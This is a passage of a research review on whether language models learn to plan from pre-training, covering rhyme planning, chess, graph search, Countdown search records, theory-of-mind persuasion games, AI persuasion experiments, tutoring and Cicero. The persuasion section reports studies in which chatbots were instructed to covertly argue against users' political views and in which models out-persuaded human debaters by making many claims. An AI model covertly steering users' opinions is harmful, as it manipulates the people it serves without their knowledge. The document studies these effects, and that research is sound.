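Several of these studies compared base models with tuned ones. Maar and colleagues tested both versions of every model except Qwen-3 32B, which has no public base version. They found preparation for rhymes in the base models too, though it was generally weaker. Some of that difference may arise because the base models rhyme less well, since a model that often fails to rhyme will also fail to follow a new rhyme.

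In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, by contrast, the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better with articles than the tuned ones, and tuning helped only with "is" and "are". The effect of post-training therefore seems to depend on what the model is trained to do.

The base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 coding problems on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The comparison favours the tuned model because they selected problems that it solved, and the planning problems may also have been harder.

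One of those problems shows what refinement could mean. The program had to calculate how many balls are in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model had features for both the "2" in this formula and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula that contained the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. It already had a representation of the right continuation, but a competing representation had more influence on its output.

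Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model to prepare for a coming noun or rhyme without post-training. It is less certain whether it can also teach a model to choose a particular rhyme at the line break and write the whole line toward it, as Claude did. The clearest evidence of this planning comes from models with extensive post-training, and Anthropic hasn't released their base versions for comparison.

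## Learning to search from solutions and from records of search

A filed legal brief or a published couplet leaves out the writer's false starts. Games and puzzles are useful for studying how this omission limits what a model learns, because a computer can check every answer and write out every dead end.

### Learning chess from the moves alone

The record of a chess game lists the moves but not what the players considered. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on 16 million such records from the website Lichess. The model received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and was trained only to predict the next character, without being given the rules.

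The model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. That level plays at about 1,300 on the Elo rating scale, which puts the model at roughly 1,400. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying memorised games.

A probe read the contents of each square from the model's hidden states with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. Karvonen then erased a piece from the hidden states without changing the text. The model's moves were legal on the altered board 92% of the time, compared with 41% without the erasure, so the model uses this internal representation of the board to choose moves.

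The hidden states also held an estimate of the players' skill. After 20 random opening moves, the model scored 17% against Stockfish, but 43% once Karvonen added a vector that represents strong play. This is likely because random moves resemble weak play, so the model predicted more weak moves. A model trained on human games predicts the move these players would make, which may be worse than the best move it could find.

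None of this shows that the model looks ahead. It can work out the board position from the moves already played, and Karvonen didn't test whether it considers the opponent's replies. The players in the training games had an average rating of 1,690, which Karvonen considers above the model's level.

### Playing better than the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on Lichess games in which no player's rating exceeded a fixed limit. The models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, but the model trained with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass it.

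The improvement depends on temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the model's most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, each move is chosen with the probability the model assigns it. Near zero, the most likely move is almost always chosen. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect predictor at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player in its data.

Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in a critical position, while the other 60% spread their mistakes evenly over ten other moves. A model that has learned these frequencies finds the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at a temperature near zero. If a game has three such positions, lowering the temperature raises the chance of playing all of them correctly from 6.4% to 100%. The model improves by in effect choosing the players' most common move, without looking further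 ahead than the players who found it.

A vote doesn't help when most players make the same mistake, which may be why the strongest of the three models failed to improve. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't play like a player rated 2,000 who makes random errors. They also found that lowering the temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and very little in most, as expected if the benefit comes from avoiding occasional blunders.

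The experiment doesn't rule out some search inside the network, but search isn't needed to explain the ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning.

### Paths that the data never joins

Voting can only select among moves that somebody made, but planning often requires combining steps that nobody has combined before. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this, using paths through a fixed network of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training text named a start and a goal, then gave a path between them. The models had to learn the network from these paths and find paths between new pairs of nodes.

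For example, suppose the training texts include the trips 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 → 5, and node 1 also leads to node 6, which is a dead end. A person going from 1 to 5 would join the two trips and go to node 2 first. The trained models did well when a training trip to the goal passed through a neighbour of the start. They did much worse when they had to join several trips, and six-layer models had the same difficulty as one-layer models.

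Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the data:

P(next = k | current = i, goal = j) = N(i, j, k) / N(i, j)

N(i, j) counts how often a training path toward j passes through i, and N(i, j, k) counts how often k comes next. The analysis uses a one-layer model that adds a score for moving from i to k and a score for visiting k on the way to j. In the example, no training path to node 5 visits node 2, so each of these paths lowers the score for visiting node 2 on the way to node 5. The score for visiting node 6 falls in the same way, which leaves the model with no basis for preferring either node.

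The proof covers only this simple model. A deeper network could combine the facts, but combining them would not lower the loss on these texts. Different training data can change the outcome. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models to memorise one graph, and after learning each edge in both directions, the models reached goals whose paths they had never seen.

### Learning to search a graph in the prompt

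A model can also learn to search a graph that first appears in its prompt. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and trained them to name the next node on a path to the goal. They trained a six-layer model on 883 million of these problems, with graphs of up to 41 nodes.

The choice of training puzzles made a large difference. In graphs drawn at random, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these stayed unreliable on longer searches. So Saparov and colleagues built a balanced set in which every search length up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A model trained on it was almost perfect at every length. A model trained only on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

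They then reconstructed the method the model had learned. Each node's hidden state stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. At every layer, the model expands this set by adding the set stored at a node on its edge, so the set can double in size. If node 1's set includes node 3 and node 3's set includes node 5, one more layer adds node 5 to node 1's set. The model does this for all nodes at once and never has to try a path and turn back.

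This is clear evidence that next-token training on answers alone can produce real search. But as the graphs grew, the chance that an eight-layer model learned the task fell almost to zero, and larger models didn't learn it more reliably. Writing out the search step by step made the task easier, although the models still struggled with larger graphs.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and most of them, unlike ordinary language models, could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. A version that could attend only to earlier positions had the same trouble as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger models might still acquire the ability.

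In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain part of the sensitivity to data. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across (27 steps for three layers). The model learns an exact method when trained on graphs within this range, but if most of the training graphs are larger, it learns a crude rule based on how many connections each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact method once the researchers removed the larger graphs from the training data.

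If the same is true of text, a model may learn only surface cues from examples of planning that require more computation than it can do in one pass. A small model would then learn little about planning from a brief that a lawyer spent weeks arranging.

### One puzzle with and without the dead ends

Training text can also spell out a search that is too long for one pass. The usual test is Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. To make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, a finished solution needs two lines:

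```
2 + 3 = 5      leaves 5, 5
5 + 5 = 10     solved
```

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through the same puzzle with a program that follows one option to its end and then backs up:

```
2 × 5 = 10     leaves 3, 10
    3 + 10 = 13    no
    10 − 3 = 7     no
back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6      leaves 5, 6
    5 + 6 = 11     no
    6 − 5 = 1      no
back to 2, 3, 5
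2 + 3 = 5      leaves 5, 5
    5 + 5 = 10     solved
```

To predict the first line of the finished solution, a model must already know that 2 + 3 will lead to 10. No line of the longer record requires this, because the model only has to do a sum, compare the result with the target, and pick the next option the program would try. The record replaces one hard prediction with many easy ones, much as writing the path backward did in the path-star task.

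In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models with 250 million parameters on 500,000 Countdown puzzles with four numbers each. One model learned from the shortest correct solutions, while the other learned from records of twelve simple search strategies, including their dead ends. These records are long. One record of a search for a way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 contains 31 calculations, only three of which belong to the solution.

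After the same number of training updates, the model trained on search records solved 51% of new puzzles and the model trained on solutions solved 26%, even though 43% of the search records ended without a solution. The model trained on search records had to do all the arithmetic itself and made about two mistakes per record it generated, but it could often recover by trying something else.

### Search in writing against repeated guessing

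That comparison allows each model one attempt, and an attempt is much longer for the model that writes out its search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, so the model trained on finished solutions could produce many short solutions while the other wrote a long search. A puzzle was counted as solved if any of the short solutions was right. The model trained on finished solutions now did better on Countdown, but the model trained on search records stayed ahead on hard Sudoku puzzles.

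Log loss rewards a model as much for predicting a wrong step as a right one, so the Countdown model trained on records of search also learned the search program's inefficiencies. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program. The model trained on solutions, whose training data did not show the program's method, usually found its answers within ten attempts.

Training on the search records also made the model write down steps it could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues left one step of each search out of the training records, the model performed about as well as the model that guessed repeatedly.

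Repeated guessing works only if there is a way to check which answers are right. A short program can check a Countdown solution, but no program can determine which of 64 draft legal briefs will persuade the judge. Where checking is difficult, a model needs to detect its own dead ends, and finished solutions contain no examples of this. Qin and colleagues also found that models trained on search records gained more from later reinforcement learning.

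### Records of a better search

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used records of a more efficient algorithm called A\*. It keeps a list of places to explore and always explores the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to go. They logged every place A\* added to its list or explored. Some models learned to write this log followed by the best plan, and others only the plan.

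In mazes, the logs helped most when training data was limited. With 100,000 or fewer training mazes, even a 15-million-parameter model that wrote the log did better than a 175-million-parameter model that wrote only the plan.

In one version, the models had to reproduce the entire log without an error. They did so for more than 90% of new mazes, although the logs were thousands of tokens long. For a log of 2,000 tokens, that implies an error rate of about one in 19,000 per token. The compounding errors that LeCun describes evidently do little harm when the preceding text determines each next token.

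The researchers also tested Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table shows how often a model found a shortest plan in at least one of 64 attempts:

| Parameters | Plan only | Log and plan | After retraining on shorter logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 million | 86.8% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | 90.0% | 93.2% | not tested |
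| about 750 million | 92.2% | not tested | not tested |

Writing the search log gives a much smaller advantage here than in Countdown. It helped the smallest model about as much as quadrupling the model's size. Allowing 64 attempts probably reduces the advantage, since repeated guessing favours models that write only the plan.

For the last column, Lehnert and colleagues had the model solve each training puzzle 32 times and kept the shortest log that ended in an optimal plan. If that log was shorter than the original, they trained the model on it. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, produced logs 26.8% shorter than the algorithm's. The training was no longer pure imitation, because the researchers selected the logs by their results.

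### Learning to experiment by predicting an experimenter

A planner in the world often has to act to find out what works. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can learn to do this by predicting another agent's actions. They built a small world with five variables whose influences on one another changed in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the others, then chose the action that would raise a particular variable the most. They trained a small transformer-based agent only to predict the expert's actions.

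D never influenced E during training, but it was one of the main influences on E in the test, where the agent had to run its own experiments. The agent discovered the new link and used it to raise E almost as much as possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simple rules such as repeating whichever action had given the best result so far.

In this version, the agent could learn to experiment by repeating a fixed routine. The researchers therefore added a world with ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The agent learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

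The training was consequence-blind, because the agent's own experiments never affected its loss. The agent still learned to gather and use information, since the expert had done so and the data included the results of the expert's experiments. If the data had included only the expert's final actions, the agent couldn't have learned which experiments to run.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. In a text puzzle, the model could alter objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the right choice. After four worked examples in which only two of these properties mattered, it could solve puzzles that depended on the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on puzzles about the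 two familiar properties, so the result shows only what Chinchilla could do with a well-chosen prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that people publish records of this kind too. Scientific articles and accounts of debugging report what people changed, what happened and why they think it happened.

### How much deliberation people write down

Different kinds of writing preserve different parts of the search process. A forum thread about a broken program may record each guess, test and result in order, including the failures. A worked proof usually states its intermediate goals but omits failed approaches. A diary may discuss a decision at length without recording how it turned out.

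Measurements are scarce, and the most useful ones concern mathematics. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined how often base models solving Countdown puzzles checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target. Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters did all four more often than Llama-3.2 of the same size. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of these behaviors than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked.

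These models had no post-training, so the habits must come from pre-training. Neither developer has released its full training data, which makes it hard to tell whether Qwen learned them from people's writing or from text that other models generated.

Gandhi and colleagues also used a language model to look for the four habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. They then continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical documents filtered to contain more of these habits. After that, reinforcement learning improved Llama as much as it improved Qwen. This suggests that mathematical web pages contain useful traces of deliberation, but that Llama's original training data had too few of them, or too small a proportion, for Llama to learn the habits.

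*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Most modern models set subgoals and list possibilities when they reason in writing, while checking and backtracking are mainly associated with models trained to reason at length. The paper hypothesizes that pre-training already exposes models to all of these skills in mathematics, which makes the skills easier to bring out later.

*Project Aletheia* (2026), a small experiment, directly tested the effect of removing false starts from training text. It trained small language models on 496 solutions to logic puzzles. One version of the solutions included the contradictions that the solver ran into and the repairs. The other left these out and presented only the reasoning that led to the same answers. Only models trained on the first version ever detected and repaired a contradiction, and they did so in just 5% of cases.

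Deliberation could be rare in ordinary text and still plentiful in total. If it made up only 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set, that would be 10 billion tokens. The Countdown search records contained at most about 2 billion, since there were 500,000 of them and the model could read no more than 4,096 tokens of each. However, the Countdown records all used the same format for the same game, while written deliberation covers thousands of subjects and skips many steps, so a model would probably need far more of it to learn a general method.

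A base model that had learned to deliberate in writing would also rarely do so. Given the opening of a legal brief, it should predict the rest of a finished brief, because that is what follows such openings in its training data. Like the chess model that played badly after random moves, it may be able to do better than the text it predicts.

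## Persuasion, teaching and cooperation

A Countdown puzzle contains all the information needed to plan a solution. A tenant who wants to delay a rent increase may have to ask what the landlord knows and wants, because the best argument depends on it. If models learn to plan from text that people wrote to change each other's minds, they should be able to plan conversations like the tenant's.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look. A model can pass by predicting that people look for things where they last saw them. Planning with theory of mind is harder, because the model has to choose words or actions that lead someone else to a particular belief or decision.

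### A listener who answers only when asked

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

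In one game, the persuader wants proposal A, but the target leans toward C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B slows development and raises public trust, the target chooses B. The persuader therefore has to disclose two of the four missing facts and hold back the other two. Disclosing everything always fails, and so does talking only about A.

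The target was a fixed-rule program that accepted every fact the persuader disclosed as true and reported its knowledge and preferences only when asked. The persuader could see this information from the start in the "revealed" condition but had to ask for it in the "hidden" condition. Persuaders could send up to eight messages and could not state false effects.

Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with five post-trained models, concentrating on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When the target's mind was hidden, people succeeded in 29% of games, 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview. (Other figures in the paper imply rates for o1-preview ranging from 10% to 20%.) A persuader who disclosed facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time. When the target's mind was revealed, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%.

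The difference between the conditions comes largely from asking questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. None of the people had succeeded after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

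The researchers then tried variations of the hidden condition, running 20 games of each. A hint that it might help to ask about preferences made little difference. After reading one example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of the time. It won 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact. It could apparently carry out both parts of the plan but seldom combined them unprompted. The base model Chinchilla, described in the previous section, likewise learned to run experiments in a text puzzle only after seeing well-chosen examples. Weaker models in MindGames asked more questions in these variations but won no more often, so they also had trouble using the answers.

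### When the listener is a person

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model that also had post-training. They ran three experiments:

1. o3 played 200 games against the same program, and the researchers compared it with the people from the first study.
2. People played the target. The researchers assigned them preferences and paid them for choosing the proposal that suited those preferences best.
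3. People played the target with their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

The table shows how often each kind of persuader succeeded:

| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

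o3 did no better than chance against the program when the target's mind was hidden. It asked nearly five questions per game but disclosed more than five facts when two would have been enough. People asked about six questions and disclosed between two and three facts.

Against human targets, o3 did better than people in both conditions, but only its lead in the revealed condition was statistically significant. The second and third experiments are also small. The researchers discarded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences they had assigned or estimated. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

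In the second experiment, o3 persuaded half of its targets in the hidden condition while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same messages, would have agreed in 2% of those games and in 2% of the games with human persuaders. Most of the success against human targets therefore came from something other than disclosing the right two facts.

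This is partly because human targets were more cooperative. They volunteered what they wanted to know, so persuaders had less need to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, whereas a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. Human targets almost never ended up worse off than the program would have, and in 19% of games they did better, because some proposals benefited both sides.

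Moore and colleagues conclude that success at persuasion is not evidence of planning around another person's beliefs. They suggest that training on mostly cooperative conversation prepares models well for helpful partners but poorly for a target that volunteers no information. This fits the view that models learn to plan from text only where the text shows the planning. A persuasive essay contains arguments but not the questions its writer asked beforehand. However, o3 was released in April 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may not do as poorly against the program.

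### Arranging what others see

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to create beliefs through actions instead of words. A model could move characters and objects between rooms, and the characters believed whatever they had last observed. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava was in the break room, the model could send both of them there, take Liam out, and then move Ava. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

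Slater and colleagues tested six post-trained models on 600 tasks. In the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time. Human participants scored between the two. The researchers also described the same situations as stories and asked the models what each character believed. GPT-5 gave at least one wrong answer in 102 cases, but in 74 of those it had given the characters the beliefs the task required when it could act.

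This is better evidence of planning than a persuasive letter, because success depends on the order of several actions and a computer can check the result. But the characters obey every instruction and have no hidden preferences, so the tasks are more like the revealed condition of MindGames. They test whether a model can work out what will change a belief, which o1-preview and o3 already did fairly well, but not whether it finds out what someone believes.

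### Long plans or dense replies

Models can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared post-trained commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Grok, with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

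In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage came mainly from how much the models wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it matched debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

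*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, compared talking with a model to reading a single 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, both of which had post-training. The single message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, or slightly more. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit from interaction, with no evidence that it was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

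Planning could explain some of the extra effect of conversation, but so could additional facts or answers to the listener's objections. If models planned around each listener, information about the listener should help them a lot, as it helped o3 against the program in MindGames. In the 2025 study, giving models participants' initial opinions and reasons, among other details, added only about 0.4 percentage points on average. The models could also learn about participants by talking with them, so the test may understate the value of that information.

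In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion over a longer period. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both post-trained. For some participants, they told the chatbot to argue covertly against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

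The researchers converted the results into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while covert persuasion moved it by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale, the covert effect was barely detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations offered the most chances had over twice as many covertly persuasive conversations as those whose earlier conversations offered the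 fewest, yet changed their minds no more.

Models might still be able to plan a long campaign of persuasion. In this experiment, the instructions limited the chatbot to brief remarks where they fitted, and it had no reason to use one week to prepare an argument for the next. Still, the persuasion trials as a whole suggest that success depends mostly on strong replies that make many claims. Better evidence of planning would be an early message that persuades nobody by itself but makes a later one more effective, like the questions people asked in MindGames.

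### Choosing what to teach

Good teachers also plan around what another person knows. A student who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and denominators separately, and needs a different explanation from one who found the right common denominator but made an arithmetic mistake. A tutor could help both with a clear general lesson on fractions, so a rise in test scores doesn't show that the tutor worked out where either student went wrong.

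*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these possibilities. The teacher watches a learner find a route through a network with rewards along the way, then reveals one connection. Suppose the learner misses a large reward that was easy to reach through one connection. A teacher who reasons backward from the route, much as Baker and colleagues' observers inferred a walker's goal, will conclude that the learner probably didn't know about that connection. A teacher who follows a simple rule might reveal the most rewarding connection even if the learner has just used it. The researchers fit mathematical versions of both strategies to each language model's choices as a teacher and compare how well each strategy explains those choices.

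A simpler test is to remove information about the student and see whether the teaching changes. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) did this with 1,350 tutoring responses from GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, removing students' errors, the skills being practised and other details from the prompts. GPT-4o had post-training, and the Llama models presumably did too. Only the larger Llama model's responses changed significantly when the errors were missing, and no model responded reliably to the other details. The study measured changes in the overall meaning of each response, which could miss a small but important correction. Even so, tutors that planned around a student's mistakes should have taught quite differently when they couldn't see them.

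In a classroom-style experiment, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that explaining each student's own errors did not detectably improve learning compared with generic explanations. Learning did improve when a tutor stepped in after every error and guided the student to the right answer. But the guided students also spent nearly twice as long practising, so the benefit may have come as much from the extra practice as from any insight into what they had misunderstood.

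A language model can teach better when it explicitly models its student. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) quotes the abstract of an older study in which one language model taught a weaker one. The teacher used a model of its student to tailor explanations, and these worked better than untailored ones. The benefit carried over to problems the teacher had not explained.

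Many tutoring systems now keep a model of the student outside the language model. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, describes systems that estimate what a student knows from past answers and use the estimate to choose the next step. It also cites a finding that tutors asked to speak at a particular proficiency level drift away from it in long conversations. These designs show that a language model can use information about a learner, but not how well it would keep track of the learner by itself.

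### Cicero's separate planner

Meta's Cicero (2022), the best-known system for negotiating with people, also kept its planning separate. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players need allies but can't enforce promises. Cicero's language model was trained first on internet text and then on messages from tens of thousands of games between people. It had none of the post-training that modern chatbots have.

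A separate system chose Cicero's moves. It predicted what each player would probably do, given the board and the conversation so far, and looked for moves that would do well against those predictions. It then passed the language model an intended move for Cicero and one for the player who would receive the message. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves, for example by proposing that France support an attack on Munich. Other programs filtered out messages that made no sense or would harm Cicero's position.

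The messages didn't include their writers' plans, so the researchers used another model to infer which moves each writer probably had in mind and attached these to the message. The language model could then learn how a player with a given plan writes, without having to come up with the plan. In an online league, Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero shows that a language model trained on human negotiation can express a plan convincingly when a separate component supplies it. It doesn't rule out that the language model could have learned to plan, because Meta decided in advance to give the planning to another component, and the model was far smaller than those of 2026. Many later tests of negotiation don't show whether language models can learn to plan either. Moore and colleagues point out that in some of them, models interpret recorded negotiations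 and don't have to decide what to say next.

### What pre-training contributes to persuasion

Nearly all the models in these experiments had extensive post-training. The closest evidence about base models comes from the 2025 study of political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open base models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 general chatbot conversations, just enough to let them hold a discussion. Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation made the models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive.

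Since the later training was identical, the improvement must come from pre-training, but it need not involve planning. A model with more pre-training has also learned more facts and writes more clearly, and in the study, replies with more factual claims were more persuasive.

The same study tested two ways to make Llama models more persuasive. The first trained them by next-token prediction on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In the second, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a separate reward model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This added 2.3 points.

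The conversations came from other language models, so they may have contained little that the Llama models hadn't already learned. The reward model also chose one reply at a time without trying out how the conversation might continue. But it was trained on 56,283 conversations in which researchers measured how much each listener's opinion changed, which a transcript alone seldom shows.

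## From predicting planners to pursuing goals

A model that predicts what a planner would write and a model that picks words for their effects can produce the same letter. Their letters differ when people don't do what works best. Suppose 70% of tenants who ask their landlords to delay a rent increase open by mentioning years of punctual payment, while 30% open by offering to sign a longer lease. Landlords agree to 30% of the letters that open with payment history and 60% of those that open with the lease offer. Suppose also that the openings cause this difference, rather than differences between the tenants who use them.

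| How a model chooses its opening | Share with the offer | Landlord agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As often as tenants do | 30% | 39% |
| Always the most common opening | 0% | 30% |
| As often as successful tenants do | 46% | 44% |
| Whichever works best | 100% | 60% |

The first row shows the result of accurate next-token prediction. Choosing the most common option made the chess models stronger, but it makes the letter worse here because most tenants use the weaker opening. The third row is still prediction. If the training text records which letters succeeded, a user can ask for a letter that persuaded a landlord, and the model will predict how such letters open. The model chooses its words for their effects only in the last row.

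### Why pre-training never rewards an easy ending

Pre-training is consequence-blind because the text already exists and the model's output can't change it. janus concludes that a prediction should depend only on how likely a continuation is to appear in the data, not on what would happen if the model wrote it. A model therefore can't lower its training loss by steering toward text that is easy to predict. People may think it can because the log loss adds up over a whole text, and janus describes this as one of the most common confusions about the subject.

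For example, suppose at a certain point in a collection of fairy tales, 10% of authors write "The End" and stop. The other 90% write "But" and add another episode, which adds 20 nats to the model's loss. The table shows the average loss for three models that give "The End" different probabilities. The last column shows what would happen if training instead scored each model on its own text.

| Probability of "The End" | Loss at the choice | Loss on the rest | Total on human tales | Total on the model's own tales |
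| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.33 | 18 | 18.33 | 18.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 18 | 18.69 | 10.69 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 18 | 20.08 | 2.33 |

In the human tales, 90% of authors went on to another episode whatever the model predicted, so its prediction at that choice doesn't change the loss on the rest of the tale. Giving "The End" too high a probability only adds to the loss at the choice, so predicting the true frequency gives the lowest total loss. If the loss were measured on the model's own tales, the model would do best by ending every story at once. Pre-training uses human tales, so it never favours the early ending.

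Feeding the model its own predictions during training would not by itself change this. In Caspar Oesterheld's toy model, described earlier, training would still not push the component that predicts the first token to make the second token easier to predict, because errors on the second token never adjust that component's weights.

Murphy and Megan, who tested OpenAI's models for steering in 2022, propose a way to check whether a trained model steers toward text that is easy to predict. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and just once a strange symbol and a long row of a's follow it. A model that steers toward easy text should write the symbol after "this" far more often than once in 10,000. Murphy and Megan would be surprised if GPT-3 did so.

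Murphy and Megan asked models to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B. In the main set of 1,088 prompts, one answer was offensive and the other polite. On average, the base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference for either label. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which had post-training, favoured the label of the polite answer. OpenAI had trained most of these models on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that raters gave full marks. Rating whole answers had therefore affected the choice of a neutral first token. But Murphy and Megan realised that the models could have done this without looking ahead, by avoiding a label just because it was next to offensive words in the prompt.

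Consequence-blindness becomes less certain when the training text includes writing by earlier models, as it increasingly does. People are more likely to publish a model-written program if it runs. A later model that trains on such programs therefore learns from text selected partly for its results, even though that text is fixed before the later model's training starts. janus says the effect of this is unclear, both in theory and in practice.

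### What a predictor takes from people with goals

Consequence-blind training, which doesn't score a model's outputs by their effects, can still produce goal-directed text because many of the people in the training data have goals. To continue a novel about a scheming courtier, a model has to make the courtier act in ways that advance the scheme. janus notes that these actions serve the simulated character rather than the model, and that a model trained this way could in theory produce any behaviour.

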